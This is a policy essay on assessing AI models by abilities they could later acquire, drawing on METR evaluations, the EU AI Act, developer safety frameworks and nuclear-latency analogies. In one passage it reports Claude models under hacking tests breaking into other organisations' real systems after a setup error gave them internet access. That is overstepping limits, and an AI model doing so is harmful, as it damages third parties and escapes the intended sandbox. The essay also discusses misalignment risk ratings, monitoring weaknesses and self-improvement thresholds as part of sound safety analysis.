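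What a system can do now is no longer easy to measure either. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. It gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities with the tasks it had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from November, finds that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

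An uncertain estimate can still show which of two systems is riskier. Suppose B's chance of learning from the manual is between 20 and 95 percent, and the manual is available in between 1 and 50 percent of deployments. B's chance of success is then between 5.1 and 31 percent. That range is too wide for setting an insurance premium, but B is riskier than C at every point in it. The range is also wide partly because no one has tested how often B learns from the manual. Testers could soon find out by giving the manual to a few hundred copies of B, and would then have to guess only how often it is available.

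Precaution also limits the model's ability to learn, which makes it useful. A company that buys B wants it to learn from the company's own manuals. Suppose one deployment in 1,000 includes an attempt at the harmful task, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is then $94 per deployment for B and $50 for C. If B's ability to learn is worth more than $44 per deployment to its users, replacing B with C would do more harm than good. If each success did $100 million of damage, that ability would have to be worth more than $4,400 per deployment to justify keeping B.

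A developer can usually take a less drastic precaution than giving up the learner. If the developer could keep this one manual away from B, the expected damage would fall to $50 and B could go on learning everything else. An assessor using the narrow standard would have no reason to look for such a precaution, because the assessment doesn't include the manual. Some abilities don't depend on a single manual. General programming skill, for example, is much of what hacking requires, and a developer can't withhold it from a programming model.

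### The potential president

Another objection comes from moral philosophy. In the debate about abortion, some people argue that a fetus has a right to life because it could become a person who has that right. Stanley Benn answered that a potential president of the United States is not, for that reason, commander-in-chief. Joel Feinberg added that Jimmy Carter was a potential president at six years old but had no claim to give orders to the army. Someone who will qualify for a right in the future does not have it until then.

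If this is correct, it seems wrong to treat B as a dangerous model because it could become one. B is at 5 percent today, the same as C, and the assessor can treat B as dangerous once B has read the manual.

The argument works for rights because a right to command depends on holding an office, and one either holds it or doesn't. Carter had no authority over the army until his inauguration, even though the probability that he would become president had risen greatly between his childhood and election night. Risk is different because it concerns what may happen. Calling B risky doesn't treat a property it may have later as one it has now. The 8 percent chance that B will have learned the task in a given deployment is a fact about its present situation, and a reason to act before it learns.

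The Secret Service protects the main presidential candidates for months before an election, although being a candidate gives them no authority to command soldiers. Their chance of becoming president, and the attention it brings, justifies giving them bodyguards but not the nuclear codes.

Part of the objection still holds. An assessor who wrote "B can do this task" because B could learn it would make the mistake Benn described, and a reader might think B already succeeds 60 percent of the time. The accurate claim is that B succeeds 5 percent of the time now and would probably reach 60 percent with the manual.

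The objection also matters when a judgement of risk leads to a penalty. A student of locksmithing could acquire the ability to burgle houses, but it would be unjust to fine the student for that. People have a claim to be judged by what they have done, even if a prediction about them is accurate. Restrictions on a model also affect people, including developers who have broken no rule and users who only want help with their accounts. A precaution can be fair to them if the danger is large enough and the burden is small, as with airport searches. Punishment requires fault, however, and a developer isn't at fault merely because somebody could teach the model something harmful.

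### States that could build a bomb

Governments have long judged one another by the abilities each could acquire. A country has *nuclear latency* if it has the technology to build nuclear weapons but hasn't built them. The technology is mainly enrichment or reprocessing, which can produce fuel for power stations or the material for a bomb.

Japan is the standard case. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Japan has ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and lets international inspectors into its facilities, and no credible analyst thinks it has a bomb. Yet the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could build a crude one within a year. Other analysts think two years is more realistic, and some think it would take less than six months. So estimates of how quickly Japan could acquire the ability differ by a factor of four or more, even though inspectors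 know the country well.

The chapter describes three ways a country without a bomb might use its latency to deter an attack. It can threaten to build weapons if provoked. It can let an attacker expect nuclear retaliation once the country has built a bomb. Or it can leave others unsure whether it already has one.

Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear bomb shows why the time needed to acquire an ability matters. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein began a crash programme to have a bomb by April 1991. American commanders worried that Iraq might already have one, but they attacked anyway, and Iraq had lost the war by the end of February. Even on schedule, the bomb would have come too late for the war, and the programme might have missed its date even if the war had gone on. The time it takes to acquire an ability has to be compared with the time available, just as B's study time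 has to be compared with the interval between tests.

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear latency helps the countries that have it. According to Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, it could serve as a "virtual deterrent" and a bargaining chip, or it could attract sanctions and preventive strikes. They compared measures of latency with military and bargaining outcomes, and their results suggest that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Mehta and Whitlark elsewhere count 31 countries that have ever had latency, including Iran, so the evidence comes from a small and varied group. Countries with dangerous enemies may also be more likely to seek the technology, in which case some of the coercion would have happened without it.

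Others find some benefit in latency. The chapter on latent deterrence argues that latency can make a country more secure, but that getting there is difficult. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, finds that countries seeking concessions from Washington by threatening to build weapons have a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, calls the concept slippery but accepts that countries seem to gain some power to deter by being close to having a weapon. According to Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, the technology has both civilian and military uses, which leaves other countries uncertain about its owner's intentions. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) themselves wrote that very little was known about latency, even as it became more common.

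These studies measure how countries respond to latency, so we can't use them to decide whether it is right to assess anyone by acquirable abilities. They do show that an assessment can change the behaviour of whoever is assessed. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat to shoot works only with an implicit promise not to shoot if the other person stops. A government that faces the same sanctions whether or not it builds a bomb has less reason to stop short of one. Similarly, a developer has little reason to keep dangerous manuals out of its model's reach if the model gets the same risk rating either way. The weighting can prevent this if assessors lower q when a developer makes the ability harder to acquire.

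The comparison with models is inexact in other ways. A government has to decide to build a bomb, and then needs months of work in large facilities that inspectors can visit. Any user can give a model a manual in a few seconds, with no decision by its developer and nobody watching. Inspectors can also count centrifuges, but testers have no equally good measure of how fast a model will learn an arbitrary skill. Unlike a country, though, a model can be copied, so its developer can give one copy the manual and see what happens.

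### Who did the teaching?

If a user pastes the manual into the prompt and B then succeeds at the harmful task, it isn't obvious whether to attribute the risk to B, because the developer built a model that learns from manuals, the user supplied one, and somebody else wrote it.

These success rates give no basis for dividing the risk between B and the manual. C succeeds 5 percent of the time with or without the manual, and so does B without it. Only B with the manual reaches 49 percent, so removing either one eliminates all 44 extra points. Assigning 22 points to each would be only a convention. The 49 percent risk belongs to the combination, as in the case of the key and the door.

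Responsibility, by contrast, depends on what people knew and could have prevented. A user who gives B the manual in order to do harm is plainly responsible for it. The developer may share the responsibility if tests had shown that B learned the task from this manual and a simple filter would have stopped it. A company that fine-tunes its own model on dangerous material is both developer and teacher, so it can hardly blame a user. If it publishes the weights, other people can fine-tune the model on their own computers, where the company cannot see or stop them. Its one good opportunity to prevent the harm is before publication, when it has the most reason to ask what others could teach the model.

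If an agent finds the manual by itself, it has no teacher, so the people who could have intervened are those who gave it internet access and decided how closely to watch it. Two models that might have the same score after learning can also differ in how they learn. One needs a determined person to select its lessons, as the nail needs someone with a magnet, so the likelihood of harm depends on how many such people there are. The other can learn by itself with a browser, so the likelihood of harm depends mainly on its aims and the access it has.

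Real incidents mix these contributions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models being tested for hacking ability broke into other organisations' real systems. One evaluation partner had built all four tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the open internet. They also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is usual in such tests.

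The models already had the skill, and the faulty setup removed an obstacle, like the person who pulls away the pillar in Aristotle's example. It is fair to call that person an accidental cause in physics, but that would be a poor excuse for an engineer who was supposed to check the pillar. Assessors would have needed to examine both the models' skill and the connection, because the exercise became a break-in when the models attacked what they found through that connection.

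### A low rating that depends on weakness

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risk from its models. Its August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The previous rating had been "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that they agreed with it, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think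 the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed.

A system's risk rating may be low because the system is unlikely to attempt harm or because it is unlikely to succeed, and the difference matters a great deal if it can acquire new abilities. Suppose one system has a 50 percent chance of trying to cause some harm and a 1 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. Another has a 1 percent chance of trying and a 50 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. The overall risk is 0.5 percent for both. If both then learn enough to be sure of success, and their aims stay the same, the risk from the first rises to 50 percent, because its lack of ability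 was what kept the risk low, while the risk from the second rises to only 1 percent.

METR said the evidence couldn't rule out that Anthropic's models would try, not that they probably would. The argument therefore rests mostly on the models' limited capability, and what they could soon learn or obtain is part of the evidence for a rating of that kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". They could also change suddenly for reasons other than scale, which means larger models and more training.

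In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, on AI that automates AI research, this time with much more access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. But this means that the finding of low risk could go out of date quickly.

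METR's earlier conclusion about Mythos 5 has the same weakness. METR judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks, and had seen it choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. A better harness or a good set of notes might correct some of these shortcomings without changing the weights, as the Schema harness did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The conclusion would be more useful if METR stated which tools and notes the model had and how long it expected the conclusion to hold.

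METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic argued that its finding of very low risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. People can use such a scope to decide when they need a new assessment. To account for abilities a system could acquire, the scope would have to specify more than the model, because the same weights may fall outside it when given a new harness, a larger budget or six months of saved notes.

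## Do laws and safety frameworks count acquirable abilities?

Model B succeeds at a harmful task 5 percent of the time without the manual and 49 percent of the time with it. A developer that tests B without the manual will record 5 percent. Whether that test is enough depends partly on the rules the developer has to follow. In the European Union, the AI Act binds companies that put models on the market. The leading developers have also written their own safety frameworks, which name some dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each and describe what the company will do when a model reaches it.

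### The EU's criteria for systemic risk

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model poses such a risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

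Better Regulation's text of *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account" in that decision. The table sorts them by subject, and all its quoted phrases come from the fifth criterion, point (e).

| Criterion | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters, training data, training compute | how much went into the model |
| Kinds of input and output | present competence |
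| "the number of tasks without additional training" | present competence |
| "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks" | ability to learn |
| "level of autonomy and scalability" | partly competence, partly resources |
| "the tools it has access to" | access to tools |
| Reach in the EU market, number of registered users | how widely people use the model |

So the law counts the ability to learn separately from what a model can do now. It is less clear which phrase covers B. Reading a manual doesn't change B's weights, so B's success with it could count as one more task that B performs "without additional training", as the sceptic about in-context learning would say. It could also count as evidence of adaptability. The choice hardly matters for the Commission, because both phrases bear on the same decision.

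Recital 111, as the European Commission publishes it, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria but gives them no weights, so it is unclear how much either one counts. In an answer about AI agents, the Commission writes that factors like autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". The answer doesn't mention learning, though its examples aren't a complete list. Because the comparison is with the most advanced models, a small model that learned quickly from manuals but could do little else would probably not qualify.

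The 10²⁵ figure covers the computation that developers use on a model before they deploy it, including fine-tuning. An agent that improves its own notes and programs for a year after release adds nothing to that total.

The Act also puts few duties on outsiders who fine-tune a model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05 percent as much text as their original training, so an attacker could have run it some 600 times before reaching a third.

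### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail about how a company should test a powerful model, so a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describes one way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

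A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice has to examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Code treats learning as a possible source of these risks, not as one of the four. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, divides the sources into capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and propensities, such as a tendency to act against human intentions. The capabilities in the Code include learning new tasks adaptively, self-improvement, automating AI research and using tools. A third group, *affordances*, covers features of the model's surroundings, such as the tools and computing power it can use.

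The Code's instructions for testing matter more for B. Testers have to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could, which may take fine-tuning, tools and a good harness. Their tests also have to match the way the company expects people to use the model. If a realistic attacker would have the manual, a test of B without it doesn't meet the first requirement.

The Code also requires a company to leave a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, to cover abilities that the model may gain after testing or that the tests failed to bring out. The company must revise its report on a model if further training, new tools or more computing per answer materially changes what the model can do.

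### How large a margin?

Each company has to work out the size of its margin for itself. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a useful unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They wanted to compare very different improvements that people make after a model's main training, such as a better prompt, a web browser or a program that picks the best of several answers. Their unit is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which developers would have to multiply the training compute to get the same improvement from training alone. If s(C) is the score of a plain model trained with compute C, and s⁺(C) is its score with the improvement, the gain g is the number for which

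s(gC) = s⁺(C)

Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a score, and a new harness adds 7 points. Then g is 10⁰·⁷, or about 5, so the harness raises the score as much as training with five times the compute would. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to increasing training compute by more than a factor of 5, and some by more than a factor of 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

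Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set a margin in similar terms. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of 6 below the danger level in *effective compute*, which combines computing with improvements in algorithms. The company would test again after a fourfold increase. Suppose a model was 6 times below the danger level at one test. Its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 1.5. A new harness worth a factor of 5 would then put the model more than 3 times above the danger level. The policy also called for retests after a fixed period of improvements of this kind, at first three months and later six, to guard against this.

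Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict the precise margin needed, according to the change history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The margin had already been partly nominal. Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that some tests had left out basic methods such as picking the best of several answers.

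A fixed factor also covers less time as progress speeds up. In one example in the current policy, computing and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months (log 6 ÷ log 9 = 0.82 years). If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the same margin lasts about five months.

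More recent results suggest the factors in the 2023 survey may be too small for some tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol with the Schema harness scored far higher than the newer GPT-6 Astra with the standard one. The scores may not come from the same games, and converting them into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how scores rise with compute. But on this test, changing the harness seems to have raised the score more than moving to a new generation of model did.

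The compute-equivalent gain can't measure what a model learns from documents. No amount of extra training on other text would have taught a model the laws of the fictional country in *CL-bench*, so no value of g satisfies the equation, and no multiple of training compute is a large enough margin. The measure works for improvements that help a model use what it already knows, which B's manual doesn't do.

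### Thresholds for AI research

All three leading Western developers have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. These thresholds come closest to rules about acquirable abilities, because such a system helps to produce abilities that no current model has. But most of those abilities will belong to later models, just as the musical ability in Vetter's example belongs to the unmusical man's daughter.

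Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. The first concerns present competence, and requires that the models be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires the company to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate they would without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

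On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, in an amended stock-market filing, the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes its explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The word "expect" mattered because an assessor who could consider only present competence would have had to stop at the first finding.

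The observed evidence was very close to the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report implied a speed-up of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that July's models hadn't crossed the threshold. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that comparison uses a different baseline. Outsiders can't check the forecast itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, and Zinner notes that the removed material included forecasts for future models.

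The threshold measures the pace of progress, so it can miss a large change in what AI contributes. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate because new ideas were running out, and AI doubled it again, the overall rate would be unchanged. Under a revision made in July 2026, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met in this case, because the trend might simply continue and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is reasonable for this purpose, but AI could be doing half of the work without the threshold being met.

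Crossing a threshold now has weaker consequences than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy separates the company's own plans, such as logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

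The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

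*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the second test comes too late, since about three years' worth of progress could pass before anyone applied it. The arithmetic is right, because seven months at five times the usual pace is 35 months of progress. The objection has less force against the first test, which could in principle give a warning before any speed-up, though it would help to know what counts as a superhuman research scientist. The article also criticizes the lack of an outside evaluator for this category.

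The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and a higher one for AI that could automate a whole research team at a comparable cost. It handles margins sensibly, giving each test an alert threshold low enough to provide a warning if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The margin therefore depends on the time between rounds, and the company can shrink it by testing more often.

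### What makes a company look again

A margin only has to last until the next assessment, so it matters what triggers an assessment. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The policy no longer includes the earlier retests after six months of "accumulated post-training enhancements". If customers build a much better harness for an already public model, the policy may not call for a new analysis until the next regular report.

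OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how people can use a model makes the old assessment out of date. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and publishing the weights. Of the three frameworks, it addresses fine-tuning by outsiders most directly. Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so its policy treats modification by outsiders mainly as a problem of theft. For the most dangerous biological and chemical abilities, the policy recommends making it unlikely that even well-funded groups could cause a catastrophe by modifying stolen weights.

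OpenAI also counts tools. In September 2026 it rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model received this rating because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The rating therefore applies to the model together with tools and access that a given user may not have.

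One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on access. Its category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate ability to act alone and in secret. A company could therefore move a model into this category by giving it access to more of these assets.

These rules are changing quickly. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move assessment earlier, to when training may give a model new abilities, but it wouldn't cover what the finished model learns from a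 prompt.

### Model B under these rules

Suppose B's harmful task is a cyberattack or a step towards a known weapon, so every framework covers it. The table shows whether each rule would lead someone to test B with the manual.

| Rule | Would someone test B with the manual? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, 10²⁵ operations | No. B and C count the same if they took the same computing to train |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Not directly. The Commission would consider how well B learns when deciding whether to designate it |
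| Code of Practice | Yes, if a realistic attacker would have the manual |
| Anthropic's policy | Probably, since the argument for safety has to cover what users could do with B |
| OpenAI's framework | Probably, if testers treat the manual as part of an attacker's equipment |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Only if the manual is part of the test. Otherwise B scores 5 percent and raises no alert |
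| Retests after more training compute | No. B learns the task without any further training |

Rules that depend on quantities are the easiest to enforce, since anyone can check whether a training run passed 10²⁵ operations, but they miss B. The Code's standard suits B much better, but it relies on testers to imagine what an attacker would have. Testers who have never heard of the manual can follow the standard in good faith and still record 5 percent.

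Testers could reduce this problem by measuring how well B learns from documents in general. They could write a manual for a harmless task of similar difficulty and compare each model's scores with and without it. Only B would do much better with the manual. Testers still wouldn't know B's success rate at the harmful task, but they would know that a score of 5 percent is much less reassuring for B than for C. Annex XIII and the Code's list of capabilities both give assessors a reason to run such a test, but neither sets a maximum score.

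The hardest case for the rules is a manual published a month after B's release, with B's weights, tools and computing power unchanged. Anthropic's regular report might not cover it until up to six months later. Under the Code, the company would have to revise its report sooner if it had reason to think its case for B's safety no longer held. A company that had argued from the 5 percent alone would have such a reason as soon as it learned of the manual, but one that had tested B with similar documents and kept a margin for them might not need to change anything.
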